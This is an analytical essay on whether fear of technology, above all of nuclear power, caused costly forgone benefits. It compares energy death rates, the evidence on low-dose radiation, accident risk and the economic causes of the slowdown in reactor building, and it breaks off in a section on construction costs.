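# Fear of Technology and the Cost of Forgone Progress: Nuclear Power, Engineered Biology and Climate

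## The argument and the two errors it weighs

Several writers on technology and public policy argue that modern societies fear new technologies too much. They say this fear leads governments to ban technologies, delay them or raise their cost, and that nobody counts the lives and wealth lost as a result. Nuclear power is their main example. Some extend the argument to genetically engineered crops, medicine and deliberate intervention in the climate.

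Reactors first supplied electricity in the mid-1950s. Utilities in North America, Western Europe and Japan ordered them in large numbers during the 1960s and 1970s, and nuclear output grew rapidly through the 1970s and 1980s as those plants opened. Orders then nearly stopped in most democracies, for reasons still in dispute. Growth in output slowed, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025*, and output fell sharply after the 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant. Demand for electricity kept rising, and coal and gas met most of the increase. Nuclear plants supplied 17.5% of the world's electricity in 1996 and supply about 9% now, as pv magazine reported in *2024 record nuclear power output irrelevant to global energy landscape* (2025). Reactors generated a record 2,702 terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours each) in 2025, according to the World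 Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026), but generation from other sources has grown much faster.

The standstill is also not worldwide. Over two decades, pv magazine reported, utilities opened 104 reactors and closed 101. China opened 51 of them and closed none, so the rest of the world closed 48 more than it opened. The International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) lists ten reactors on which construction began in 2025, nine in China and one in Russia. Another count, which RenewEconomy published, adds one in South Korea.

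### False alarms and missed warnings

A government that must decide on a technology before anyone knows its full effects can make two errors. A *false alarm* is restricting a technology whose benefits outweigh its harms, as when a regulator holds back a safe and effective vaccine for five years. A *missed warning* is allowing a technology whose harms outweigh its benefits. Governments made this error in the late 1950s when they let pharmacies sell thalidomide, a sedative that many women took in pregnancy and that left thousands of children with malformed limbs.

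The loss from a false alarm is a *forgone benefit*, a gain that a technology would have brought if nobody had stopped it, delayed it or made it more expensive. In the vaccine example, it is the protection from illness that the vaccine would have given during those five years. Nobody can observe such a gain directly, so measuring it requires a *counterfactual*, an estimate of what would have happened had one thing been different. An essay on the website Human Progress cites one by the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi. Japan shut its reactors after Fukushima, and electricity prices rose. The economists estimated that over the next four years 1,280 people died of cold who would have lived had the reactors kept running.

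Officials can weigh the two errors by comparing their expected losses. Suppose they put the probability that a technology is harmful on balance at p. If it is harmful, allowing it will lead to H deaths. If it is not, restricting it will lead to B deaths that the technology would have prevented. The expected loss is p × H lives from allowing it and (1 − p) × B lives from restricting it, so restriction is the better choice only when p is greater than B / (B + H). If B is 10 and H is 90, the threshold is 10%.

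If the officials overlook nine-tenths of the forgone benefit and enter B as 1, their threshold drops to about 1.1%. They will then restrict every technology with these stakes whose chance of being harmful is between 1.1% and 10%, and each time they will lose more lives, on average, than they save. The complaint about excessive fear is that governments routinely make this mistake.

### The argument in five premises

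The proponents differ in emphasis, but most versions of the argument need the following premises.

1. Nuclear power did far less harm per unit of energy than the fuels it competed with, above all coal.
2. Fear out of proportion to the risk was a main cause of nuclear power's slowdown.
3. Without the slowdown, the world would have avoided many deaths and much carbon dioxide.
4. People and governments systematically overlook losses of this kind.
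5. Decisions about other technologies share these features.

The conclusion is that societies are too cautious about new technology and should count forgone benefits when they decide.

A reader can accept some of this argument and reject the rest. Someone may agree that reactors are much safer than coal plants and still think that utilities gave them up because they cost too much. In that case the nuclear story is not an example of a false alarm, unless needless safety rules made reactors expensive. The number of deaths depends especially on whether the missing reactors would have displaced coal or something cleaner. The step from reactors to other technologies is the hardest to support, since one case, however large, cannot show how often false alarms happen. The advice to count forgone benefits hardly depends on nuclear history. If officials do tend to overlook such losses, the advice would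 be sound even if the fear of reactors had been entirely justified.

### Who makes it

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky set out much of the argument in the week of the accident at Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania plant where a reactor partly melted down on 28 March 1979. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist*, Wildavsky (1979) attacked the demand that nobody try anything new without a guarantee against error. He wrote that the steam engine would never have passed such a test. First models are rarely reliable, and they become safer because people run them, find the faults and correct them, so a society that halts development early keeps the faults. He also insisted that nuclear power's safety be compared with that of other energy sources available at a price people will pay. In his view, more expensive energy damages the health of the poor as well as their incomes.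 Yet he also wrote "I hold no brief for nuclear power", and added that he would want to limit it if it threatened to dominate the energy industry.

His book *Searching for Safety* (1988) developed the letter's argument into a general theory. Its core claim, in a passage that Human Progress reprints, is that when trying new things becomes more expensive, people depart less from past practice and forgo "chances to reduce existing hazards". Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, which means preventing a harm before it occurs, from resilience, which means building up the wealth, knowledge and organisation to recover from harms that nobody foresaw. *Risk and Safety*, an encyclopedia article he wrote with Adam Wildavsky, explains why they favour resilience. Anticipation works only if officials know what the harm will be, how probable it is and how to prevent it without making things worse, and often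 they cannot know all that. To link wealth to safety, the article cites an estimate by the lawyer Peter Huber that, for a 45-year-old man in manufacturing, a 15% rise in income reduces risk about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace.

A safety rule can even create a danger of its own. Nichols and Wildavsky, in *Nuclear Power Regulation* (1987), a shorter version of a chapter of the book, described what happened when American regulators strengthened reactor piping against earthquakes. Plants installed more and more snubbers, devices that anchor pipes to the building. One inspector told Nichols and Wildavsky that "four snubbers have become 4,000 or 5,000 snubbers." The snubbers made the piping rigid, so it suffered more stress from heating and cooling during normal operation, and they got in the way of inspectors looking for cracks. The example does not show how often this happened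 or whether reactors became less safe overall.

Stewart Brand, who founded the *Whole Earth Catalog* in 1968, came to the argument from the environmental movement. For decades he accepted the movement's case against reactors because of the problem of storing waste. In *We Are as Gods and Have to Get Good at It*, an interview about his book *Whole Earth Discipline*, Brand (2009) explained why he changed his mind. He had never thought through what societies would use instead of nuclear power, which was coal in vast quantities. He made the same complaint about engineered crops, saying that European hostility had led most African governments to refuse them, a delay of perhaps 20 or 30 years in the region that most needed better harvests. He also wanted engineers to begin trying out ways of cooling the planet, possibly starting with sulphur dioxide in the stratosphere over the Arctic alone. *Rethinking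 Green* (Brand, 2009), the talk that launched the book, combined these subjects into a single programme, presenting nuclear power and genetic engineering as "green" and geoengineering as something that may prove necessary.

Brand's version has little to do with distrust of government, since he wanted the large economies to make coal illegal. He also judged solar and wind power too dilute to matter enough, a forecast that has held up poorly. The economist John Quiggin (2023) noted that the world was adding around 400 gigawatts of solar panels a year by 2023, almost as much as the entire installed capacity of nuclear power. A gigawatt of panels generates only about a fifth as much electricity in a year as a gigawatt of reactors, so the comparison overstates solar's contribution. Even so, Quiggin has a point when he calls solar power, rather than nuclear, the best example for a technological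 optimist, because it became cheap quickly and, after some early subsidies, markets drove most of its spread.

J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who has worked on nanotechnology, makes the largest claim about lost wealth. In *Where Is My Flying Car?*, Hall starts from energy use per American, which grew by about 2% a year for two centuries and then stopped growing in the 1970s. Fifty more years at that rate would have multiplied it by about 2.7. In WhoWhatWhy's interview *Why Doesn’t Our Technology Live Up to Our Science Fiction?*, Hall described checking forecasts from the 1950s and 1960s against the energy each would have required. Those that needed less than about 10 kilowatts per person, the level at which growth stopped, generally came true, and those that needed much more did not. Hall blames "ergophobia", a fear of energy itself, and says that opponents of reactors deliberately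 misled a public that already confused power plants with bombs. The pattern in the forecasts cannot establish the cause. Energy use levelled off in a decade with two oil price shocks, and Hall also gives another reason, that people who were already comfortable stopped striving for more.

Adam Thierer, a policy researcher, first made his case about the internet, drones and driverless cars, and later extended it to reactors and to Golden Rice, a rice engineered to supply vitamin A. The investor Marc Andreessen made a much blunter version of the argument famous. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) recalled President Nixon's call for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000 and described the failure to deploy civilian reactors on a large scale as "perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in my lifetime". He treats forgoing a technology's benefits as morally equal to killing,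 and gives the example of artificial intelligence, calling deaths it would have prevented had it not been slowed "a form of murder".

Popular versions of the argument can contain careless numerical errors. In *Technophobia has a body count*, a 2025 essay on technologies including reactors, stem cells and engineered crops, Jeffries credits the American nuclear fleet with preventing 1.8 million early deaths and infers that a fleet two or three times the size would have prevented another two to four million. But the 1.8 million figure comes from a calculation by researchers at NASA and Columbia University that covered reactors worldwide. The American share is much smaller, so Jeffries's estimate for a larger fleet is also too high.

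### Counting benefits and presuming in favour

Some of these writers conclude only that whoever decides on a technology should count forgone benefits as fully as harms. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, argues on his blog The Technium, for example, that inaction causes problems too and that these belong in the calculation. Others go further and conclude that governments should presume in favour of new technology and make those who would restrict it prove their case.

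The calculation above separates the two. Counting B at its full value raises the threshold for restriction from 1.1% to the correct 10%. A presumption may raise it further. If opponents must show that a technology is more likely harmful than not, the threshold becomes 50%, and a government will allow one with a 30% chance of being harmful. With the same stakes, allowing that technology results in 27 deaths on average, and restricting it results in 7. A presumption therefore needs further support, and Wildavsky's account of learning offers some. Trials reveal which technologies are harmful, while a ban made in ignorance prevents people from finding out. This argument works where the first errors are small enough to learn from. Brand attached a similar condition. His "vigilance principle", in the extracts that Cool Tools published from *Whole Earth Discipline* (2009), combines the freedom to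 try things with constant monitoring for trouble.

Thierer (2016), in *Permissionless Innovation*, argues for the strong conclusion, with limits. He says the default should be "innovation allowed", with the burden of proof on those who favour restriction, but he denies that this is an absolutist position and accepts that precaution is sometimes necessary if a rigorous comparison of benefits and costs supports it. Elsewhere in the book he sets a higher bar, writing that policymakers should not restrict new technologies without clear evidence of "actual, not merely hypothesized, harm". Such evidence cannot exist for a technology that nobody has yet used. Andreessen allows no exceptions and wants to discard the precautionary principle, the family of rules that permit or require action against a possible harm before anyone has proved it.

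In *The Proactionary Principle*, the philosopher Max More tried to write a replacement for the precautionary principle. He traces the precautionary principle to German environmental policy and to conferences on the North Sea, which does not fit Andreessen's statement that its inventors meant it to stop nuclear power. More's text drew on a 2004 meeting of the Extropy Institute, an organisation devoted to enhancing human beings through technology. It grew from seven rules to nine in July 2005 and to ten in the draft that More (2005) circulated that November. Many of the rules express the modest conclusion. Under them, decision makers should estimate the opportunities lost by abandoning a technology, include the risks of whatever would replace it, treat natural and technological risks alike, and set a date to reconsider.

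Two other rules bring the principle close to the strong conclusion. The burden of proof falls on those who propose restrictions, and the July version, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), permits restriction only where a possible impact has "both significant probability and severity". Suppose a technology has a 1% chance of costing 5,000 lives and otherwise saves 10. The expected loss is 50 lives from allowing it and about 10 from restricting it, but a reader who considers 1% insignificant would have to allow it. More gives irreversible impacts priority over temporary ones and tells decision makers to prefer the measure with the highest expected value, which here would be restriction. But he places both instructions in a rule for choosing among remedies for side effects, and he doesn't specify how low a probability must be to count as insignificant.

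## How dangerous nuclear power has been

The argument's first premise is that nuclear power did far less harm per unit of energy than the fuels it competed with. Testing this requires comparing deaths per unit of electricity, because coal plants supply much more of the world's power and would kill more people in total even if they were no more dangerous per unit. The rates below come from Our World in Data's widely used compilation, *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?*

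| Source | Deaths per TWh | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 25 | Air pollution and accidents, at European rates |
| Oil | 18 | Air pollution and accidents, at European rates |
| Gas | 3 | Air pollution and accidents, at European rates |
| Hydropower | 1.3 | Accidents from 1965 to 2021, mostly one dam failure |
| Wind | 0.04 | Accidents from 1990 to 2013 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 | Chernobyl and Fukushima, including deaths from the Fukushima evacuation |
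| Solar | 0.02 | Accidents from 1990 to 2013 |

The rates for coal, oil and gas come from a 2007 paper in *The Lancet* and are probably too low for the world. They are based on European plants, which have better pollution controls than most and tend to be farther from cities than plants in countries such as China. Later research also found that polluted air is more harmful than scientists thought in 2007. Multiplying the rates by the world's electricity output from these fuels in 2021 gives 280,000 deaths a year, while newer studies of air pollution imply between 1.1 and 2.55 million. Under the newer estimates, coal kills 93 to 224 people per TWh.

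Hydropower's rate depends almost entirely on the 1975 failure of China's Banqiao dam. Our World in Data attributes 171,000 deaths to it, 97% of hydropower's total. Works in Progress' *How to lie about radiation*, an essay against strict radiation rules, gives a minimum of 25,000 drownings, which would lower the rate to about 0.2. The wind and solar figures come from a database of accidents reported in English or translated into it. The gaps between wind, solar and nuclear are smaller than the uncertainty in each, so the table cannot be used to rank them.

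The nuclear figure is 2,747 deaths divided by 96,876 TWh. It leaves out cancers among uranium miners, but this matters little, because an older Our World in Data calculation that counted deaths from mining and milling still put nuclear 99.7% below coal. The Chernobyl toll matters much more. Our World in Data now uses 433 deaths, but in 2017 it thought the toll was probably in the tens of thousands, according to Boing Boing's *Nuclear energy is the safest major energy source* (2017). The two numbers differ mainly because of different assumptions about very small doses of radiation.

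### From small doses to large death tolls

The sievert is a unit of radiation dose, weighted for the biological harm that each type of radiation does. The average American receives about 2.5 millisieverts (thousandths of a sievert) a year from natural sources. Almost all specialists agree that doses above 100 millisieverts, about 40 years of natural exposure, raise the risk of cancer, as Beyea noted in *The scientific jigsaw puzzle*. The main evidence comes from survivors of the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

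For smaller doses, most regulators use the linear no-threshold model (LNT), the assumption that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, with no dose free of risk. If 1 sievert adds 5 percentage points to a person's chance of dying of cancer, then 1 millisievert adds a thousandth of that, or 1 in 20,000.

Under LNT, the number of deaths in a population depends only on the sum of everyone's doses, known as the *collective dose*. Suppose an accident gives 10 million people 1 millisievert each. The collective dose is 10,000 person-sieverts, and at 5% per sievert LNT predicts 500 deaths. It also predicts 500 deaths if 10,000 people receive 1 sievert each. Doctors would notice the extra deaths in the smaller group, but nobody could detect them among the 10 million, because around two million of those people will die of cancer anyway and chance alone can shift that total by more than a thousand.

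Our World in Data's *What was the death toll from Chernobyl and Fukushima?* sorts Chernobyl's deaths by how well researchers can establish them. The explosion in April 1986 killed two workers. Another 134 workers and firefighters developed acute radiation sickness, and 28 of them died within months. A further 19 had died by 2006, many from unrelated causes. Children drank milk containing radioactive iodine, which collects in the thyroid gland. The UN's scientific committee on radiation, UNSCEAR, counted 19,233 thyroid cancers between 1991 and 2015 among people who were under 18 at the time of the accident, and attributed about a quarter of them to it. Doctors can usually cure this cancer. Fifteen patients had died by 2005, and survival rates suggest an eventual total of between 96 and 385 deaths. Soviet officials could have prevented most of these cases by keeping the contaminated milk off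 the market, as Britain did for 44 days after a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957.

Adding these groups gives the 433. This total excludes other cancers among the millions of people who received small doses, and the higher estimates come from using LNT to count them. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies, predicted up to 4,000 deaths among roughly 600,000 of the most exposed people. Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues extended the calculation to all of Europe in 2006 and estimated about 16,000 deaths. Ian Fairlie and David Sumner, in a report for a Green member of the European Parliament that year, estimated as many as 60,000. In a book, Alexey Yablokov and two co-authors attributed 985,000 deaths to the accident by comparing death rates between regions. The New York Academy of Sciences published the book in English without peer review.

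The nuclear death rate depends on which Chernobyl toll is used. It is 0.07 deaths per TWh with a toll of 4,000, 0.19 with 16,000 and 0.64 with 60,000. Even the highest of these rates is less than a quarter of the rate for gas and about a fortieth of the rate for coal. Only Yablokov's toll, which gives about 10 deaths per TWh, would make nuclear power deadlier than gas, and it would still be less deadly than coal. The first premise therefore holds even if LNT is correct.

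Several scientific bodies that accept LNT for setting dose limits object to using it to estimate deaths. The Health Physics Society (2024), an American association of radiation-safety specialists, wrote that multiplying small risks by large populations leads to "unsupportable claims" about cancer. UNSCEAR has also advised against the practice, citing uncertainty. The Breakthrough Institute's *‘No Clinically Observable Effects’ From Fukushima Radiation* treats this advice as proof that LNT fails below 100 millisieverts, but an uncertain risk can still be real. Thompson (2012), in *Unmasking the truth*, argued that experts who accept LNT in scientific discussion should also accept what it implies.

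Thompson is right about the logic. An official comparing expected losses has to use some number for the harm from small doses, and leaving them out means using zero. The case against coal also relies on multiplying small risks by large populations. Epidemiologists have much better evidence about coal, because they can observe higher death rates at ordinary levels of pollution. But someone who relies on this method for coal cannot reject it for radiation merely because the individual risks are small.

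### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

Three Mile Island released very little radiation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates that about two million people nearby received 0.01 millisieverts on average, less than two days of natural background radiation, and that nobody at the edge of the site received more than 1 millisievert. The collective dose was about 20 person-sieverts, and LNT predicts one death from that dose. Epidemiologists who studied cancer around the plant found no clear link to the accident.

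Most of the deaths at Fukushima resulted from the evacuation. More than 160,000 people left the area, some under orders and some out of fear, and many spent months in crowded gyms and schools. The Japanese government attributes one death to radiation, a worker who developed lung cancer, and 2,313 to the stress of evacuation, the removal of patients from care and the disruption of hospitals. Gapminder's *Fear of nuclear* cites a study that found 61 very old and critically ill people died during the hasty evacuation itself. These deaths are hard to separate from the effects of the tsunami, and nobody knows how many cancers the evacuation prevented. UNSCEAR expects no discernible increase in radiation-related illness among the public, though there could be an increase too small to detect.

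Evacuation accounts for 84% of the deaths included in nuclear power's death rate. Without those deaths, the rate would be about 0.005 per TWh. Including them is reasonable because having to evacuate a city is one of the dangers of nuclear power, though a smaller or slower evacuation might have saved many of these people.

### The evidence at low doses

Nuclear workers provide the most direct test of LNT, because they wear badges that record their doses over decades. The International Nuclear Workers Study (INWORKS) followed 309,932 workers in France, Britain and the United States (Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues, 2023, *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers*). By the end, 103,553 had died, 28,089 of them from solid cancers, meaning cancers outside the blood and lymph.

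The researchers compared workers of the same country, age, sex, birth period and type of job. They modelled the solid-cancer death rate as a baseline multiplied by 1 + βZ, where Z is the total dose, in grays, that a worker had received up to ten years earlier. For the gamma rays and X-rays relevant here, one gray equals one sievert. They estimated β at 0.52, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.27 to 0.77. By this estimate, the average recorded dose of about 21 milligrays would raise a worker's solid-cancer death rate by about 1%.

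The slope was steeper among workers with low total doses, whereas it should have flattened towards zero if small doses were harmless. β was 1.12 among workers with less than 100 milligrays and 1.38 among those with less than 50, though the interval for the second estimate ran from 0.20 to 2.60. Below 20 milligrays the interval ran from −1.33 to 4.06, which is compatible with harm, no effect or a benefit. The study is therefore evidence against a threshold near 100 milligrays but cannot exclude one near 10.

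The study's main weakness is that nobody recorded who smoked. Richardson and colleagues checked indirectly whether smoking had affected the results. Leaving out lung cancer lowered β only to 0.46, and they found little sign that workers with higher doses had more chronic lung disease, as they would if they smoked more. It is harder to explain why β was 0.20 for workers hired before 1958 and 1.22 for those hired later. Better radiation badges may account for part of this gap. A commentator argued that such variation makes worker studies difficult to interpret, and Richardson, Laurier and colleagues (2025) defended the studies in *Worker studies and their interpretation*.

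Studies of other workers also found that cancer risk rises with radiation dose, but by different amounts. Haylock, Gillies and colleagues (2018), in *Cancer mortality and incidence following external occupational radiation exposure*, estimated an excess relative risk of 0.28 per sievert for 167,003 British workers, many of whom are also in INWORKS. Workers at Mayak, the Soviet plutonium plant, showed an excess a quarter to a third as large as that in INWORKS. A review by Canada's nuclear regulator, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *INWORKS*, concludes that the INWORKS study supports LNT and requires no immediate change in the rules.

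Newer studies add less than their headlines suggest. *US Million Person Study on low dose rate exposures to radiation* (nuclear-news, 2026) describes early results from about 600,000 workers and veterans, including a leukaemia risk and some evidence of more solid cancers. That account comes from Fairlie, who co-wrote the estimate of up to 60,000 Chernobyl deaths. The study's researchers have not yet published an overall risk per unit of dose. *Radiation-related cancer deaths more common in aircrew than other occupations, study finds* (Bowler, 2026) reports that cancers of types linked to radiation appeared on 6.9% of American flight attendants' death records, among the highest shares of 500 occupations. But if few people in a group die of heart disease, cancer will account for a larger share of the group's deaths, whatever its radiation dose.

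*External ambient radiation exposure and cancer mortality trends around Qinshan*, by contrast, reports no measurable change in cancer deaths around the Chinese nuclear plant. The estimated dose was at most 0.09 millisieverts a year. At that dose over 30 years, the linear no-threshold (LNT) model would predict about one extra death among 7,400 people, far too few for such a study to detect. The result is therefore consistent with both LNT and a threshold below which radiation does no harm.

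The biological argument for a threshold is that cells repair damaged DNA, so a dose received slowly should do less harm than the same dose received at once. The Health Physics Society points to laboratory studies in which slow doses had smaller effects, and says that studies of people have not consistently found harm from less than 100 millisieverts spread over many years. Sacks, Meyerson and Siegel (2016) go further and call LNT an assumption without empirical foundation. Works in Progress describes a natural experiment in Taiwan, where builders in the early 1980s unknowingly used steel contaminated with radioactive cobalt. More than 10,000 people occupied the buildings and received 400 millisieverts on average over two decades. Taiwanese epidemiologists later found fewer cancers overall than in the general population but more leukaemia among men, so both sides can cite the findings.

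However, repair could make the slope gentler or bend the curve without creating a threshold. Devanney's *the dumbest graph of all time* compares LNT with a curve on which harm rises slightly faster than the square of each day's dose. LNT predicts nine times as many deaths as this curve at 25 millisieverts in a day, and 6,000 times as many at 0.1 millisieverts. No dose is perfectly safe on such a curve, but it eliminates nearly all of Chernobyl's predicted deaths outside the most contaminated areas.

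A few researchers believe that low doses of radiation are beneficial, an idea called hormesis. The summary of von Hippel's (2026) article *The Trump administration's reckless attack on radiation protection will have long-term consequences* calls it a "fringe theory". Some places with high natural radiation do have less cancer, but *Overview of Biological, Epidemiological, and Clinical Evidence of Radiation Hormesis* acknowledges that they also tend to lie at high altitude, where the air is cleaner.

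LNT gives regulators a reason to reduce doses that are already within legal limits. Many therefore require operators to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", a rule known as ALARA. The word "reasonably" is meant to make cost part of the decision. Zhang (2026) reported in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* that the NRC proposes to drop ALARA but keep LNT, and that it gives $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a reasonable price. A person-rem is a hundredth of a person-sievert, so at a 5% risk of death per sievert, this is $10.4 million for each death avoided. The industry complains that regulators control tiny doses from reactors but ignore similar ones from food and flights, which World Nuclear News' *New approach to very low radiation doses needed, says nuclear industry* (2026) calls a "double standard".

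### What the death rate leaves out

Deaths per TWh is a historical average, and nuclear power's history may be too short to give a reliable one, because its very large accidents are rare. This is a better objection to the claim that nuclear power is safe than the risk of cancer from low doses of radiation.

Engineers tried to get around this by calculating the risk. In 1975 a team under Norman Rasmussen completed the Reactor Safety Study, known as WASH-1400, for the NRC. They traced how a serious accident could develop and combined the probabilities of the failures involved. They estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation, and that an individual's chance of being killed by accidents at 100 American reactors was less than 1 in 5 billion in any year.

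A panel from the American Physical Society objected that the study's death estimates left out cancers that would appear years later. In 1978 a review group under Harold Lewis concluded that the team had "greatly understated" its uncertainties, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. The accident at Three Mile Island two months later partly vindicated Rasmussen. It began with a small loss of coolant that operators made worse, and the study had given that sequence more weight than a large pipe break. But the study had also judged the risk from tsunamis negligible.

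The operating record cannot settle the matter either. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years and had three well-known accidents that melted cores, so the simplest estimate is one such accident per 6,700 reactor-years. With only three events, a 95% confidence interval extends from about one in 2,300 to one in 32,000. That range includes both Rasmussen's figure and an accident rate almost nine times higher.

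The severity of nuclear accidents is more uncertain than their frequency. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette analysed the dollar cost of 174 nuclear accidents and found that Fukushima accounted for 60% of the total damage. They estimated a 50% chance of another accident at least as costly within 50 years. In *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015), Wheatley and Sornette explain that if damage follows a Pareto distribution, where the chance of exceeding a cost x is proportional to x^−α, a 60% share corresponds to an α of about 0.4. An accident ten times as costly is then only 2.5 times rarer. A Pareto distribution with α below 1 has no finite average, so the average cost of past accidents is a poor guide to the next. They also found that the largest accidents exceed even this pattern, which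 suggests that beyond some point a release runs out of control.

Nuclear accidents have become less frequent. In *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012), Sornette and colleagues counted 3.6 incidents a year between Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and slightly more than two a year afterwards, even though more reactors were operating. An accident's financial cost is also a poor guide to its death toll. Fukushima was enormously expensive but killed far fewer people than the Banqiao dam failure. An accident would have had to kill about 2.4 million people for nuclear power's record to 2021 to match coal's 25 deaths per TWh, and about 290,000 to match gas. The nuclear rate is unreliable because a few rare accidents could account for most of the deaths, but almost no accident that engineers consider possible would raise it to coal's level.

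Spent fuel is harder to include because it stays dangerous for many thousands of years. If a leaking repository gave a billion people a thousandth of a millisievert a year for 10,000 years, the collective dose would be 10 million person-sieverts, and LNT would predict 500,000 deaths. Each of those people would receive about 2,500 times as much radiation from natural sources. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations most countries follow, rejects death tolls calculated over such long periods. Defenders of nuclear power add that the fuel is solid and compact, and that other energy sources also leave toxic waste. Our World in Data cites an analysis in which coal's supply chain exposes workers to more carcinogenic material than nuclear power's does.

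The most serious omission is the spread of nuclear weapons. Plants that enrich uranium for reactors can enrich it further for bombs, and reprocessing spent fuel separates plutonium. India's first nuclear explosive, tested in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Our World in Data excludes both this risk and the roughly 200 deaths from a 1957 explosion at a Soviet plutonium site because it considers them part of weapons programmes.

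Even a very small probability would change the ranking. If civilian nuclear power added 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a war that killed 100 million people, the expected loss would be 10,000 lives a year. That is 3.7 deaths for each of the 2,702 TWh that reactors generated in 2025, a higher rate than for gas. An added chance of about 1 in 1,500 would match coal's death rate. Nobody knows the true probability, and it could be close to zero.

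There are good reasons to think civilian nuclear power adds little to the risk of nuclear weapons spreading. The first five nuclear-armed states all built their bombs through military programmes, and none needed a civilian power industry. Reactors have also destroyed weapons material. Between 1993 and 2013, American plants burned fuel made from 500 tonnes of uranium out of Russian warheads. More reactors in the United States, France or China, which already have nuclear weapons, would add little to the risk, but a new enrichment plant in a country without such weapons could add a great deal.

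## What stopped reactor building after the 1970s

The argument's second premise is that fear out of proportion to the risk was a main cause of nuclear power's slowdown. Fear could have worked directly, through protests, lawsuits and votes, or indirectly, by pushing regulators to impose needless rules. But utilities also had reasons unrelated to fear to stop ordering reactors. Demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had forecast, interest rates rose sharply, builders managed many projects badly, and competitors found cheaper ways to supply power. These causes made one another worse, so nobody can say precisely how much each contributed, but the dates and construction costs can still rule out some explanations.

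### Orders, cancellations and demand

American utilities placed their last reactor order of the period in 1978, the year before the accident at Three Mile Island. They eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Hultman and Koomey (2013), in *Three Mile Island*, calculated that 40% of American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident, so the accident cannot have started the decline.

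The other 60% came later, and utilities had already spent heavily on many of those plants. The Washington Public Power Supply System stopped work on four of its five reactors and in 1983 defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds. In 1984 the owners of Marble Hill in Indiana gave up after spending about $2.5 billion, and the owners of Zimmer in Ohio decided to convert their almost finished reactor to coal. Inspectors had found shoddy construction at both sites. Public opposition was more clearly decisive at Shoreham on Long Island. After Three Mile Island the NRC began to require evacuation plans, and in 1983 the surrounding county concluded that a safe evacuation was impossible and refused to help plan one. The utility finished the plant for about $6 billion and agreed in 1989 to close it before it entered commercial service.

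Because the decline began before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the accident cannot have started it, but fear still could have. Koomey and Hultman (2011) note in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* that the anti-nuclear movement began well before 1979. The movement was winning in court by 1971. But Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap's 1994 review of opinion polls found that, until the accident, more Americans favoured building further reactors than opposed it. If fear mattered before then, it was mostly fear among an organised minority that worked through judges and regulators.

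Slower growth in demand fits the dates better. American electricity consumption grew by about 7% a year from 1960 until the early 1970s, then by about 3% a year after the oil shock of 1973. A utility that ordered a plant to open in ten years would have expected demand to nearly double by then, but at 3% it rose by only a third. Utilities usually aim for 15–20% more capacity than they need at the busiest hour of the year. According to Koomey and Hultman, they had 27% more in 1974 and 35% more a year later. Over the next nine years the margin stayed at or above 30%, peaking at 41%. Utilities with that much spare capacity had little reason to order a plant of any kind.

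Slow growth in demand cannot be the whole explanation, because utilities generated over 60% more electricity from coal in 1985 than in 1975. Coal plants were usually smaller and quicker to build, which made them less risky when nobody could forecast demand. They had also become cheaper relative to reactors. Slow growth explains why utilities ordered fewer plants, but the cost of reactors is part of why they chose coal for the ones they did build.

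High interest rates hurt reactors more than coal plants because reactors cost more and took longer to build. If a utility spends $1 billion evenly over six years and borrows at 5%, interest adds about 16% to the cost by the time the plant opens. At 10%, interest adds 35%. If the rate stays at 5% but construction takes 12 years, it adds 36%. With both the higher rate and the longer schedule, it adds 87%, far more than the two separate effects combined. American rates peaked at around 20% between 1979 and 1981. High inflation reduced the real burden, but utilities still had to find the cash before their plants earned anything.

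Competition from independent power companies came too late to explain the collapse in reactor orders. The federal Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 opened the market to these companies. Peter Bradford, a former NRC commissioner quoted by Koomey and Hultman, says the law halted nuclear construction because investors, rather than utility customers, now had to bear the risk of cost overruns. But companies outside the utility industry generated less electricity in 1979 than in 1970, and their output reached almost 400 TWh only in 1995. His argument is a much better explanation of why orders did not return in the late 1980s, when the glut of capacity was shrinking.

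### Rising construction costs

Analysts usually compare plants by *overnight cost*, which is what a plant would cost if it were built at once and so accrued no interest. *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (Congressional Budget Office, 2008) gives these averages for 75 American reactors, in 2006 dollars per kilowatt of capacity.

| Construction began | Utilities' forecast | Actual overnight cost |
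|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 612 | 1,279 |
| 1968–69 | 741 | 2,180 |
| 1970–71 | 829 | 2,889 |
| 1972–73 | 1,220 | 3,882 |
| 1974–75 | 1,263 | 4,817 |
| 1976–77 | 1,630 | 4,377 |

Reactors begun in 1968 and 1969 cost 70% more than those begun two years earlier, and most of them opened before the Three Mile Island accident. Charles Komanoff found in *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981) that the real cost of newly completed reactors rose by 142% between 1971 and 1978, while that of coal plants rose by only 68%, even though many had new pollution controls. Wages, materials and the general state of American construction affected both kinds of plant, so something specific to reactors must account for the gap.

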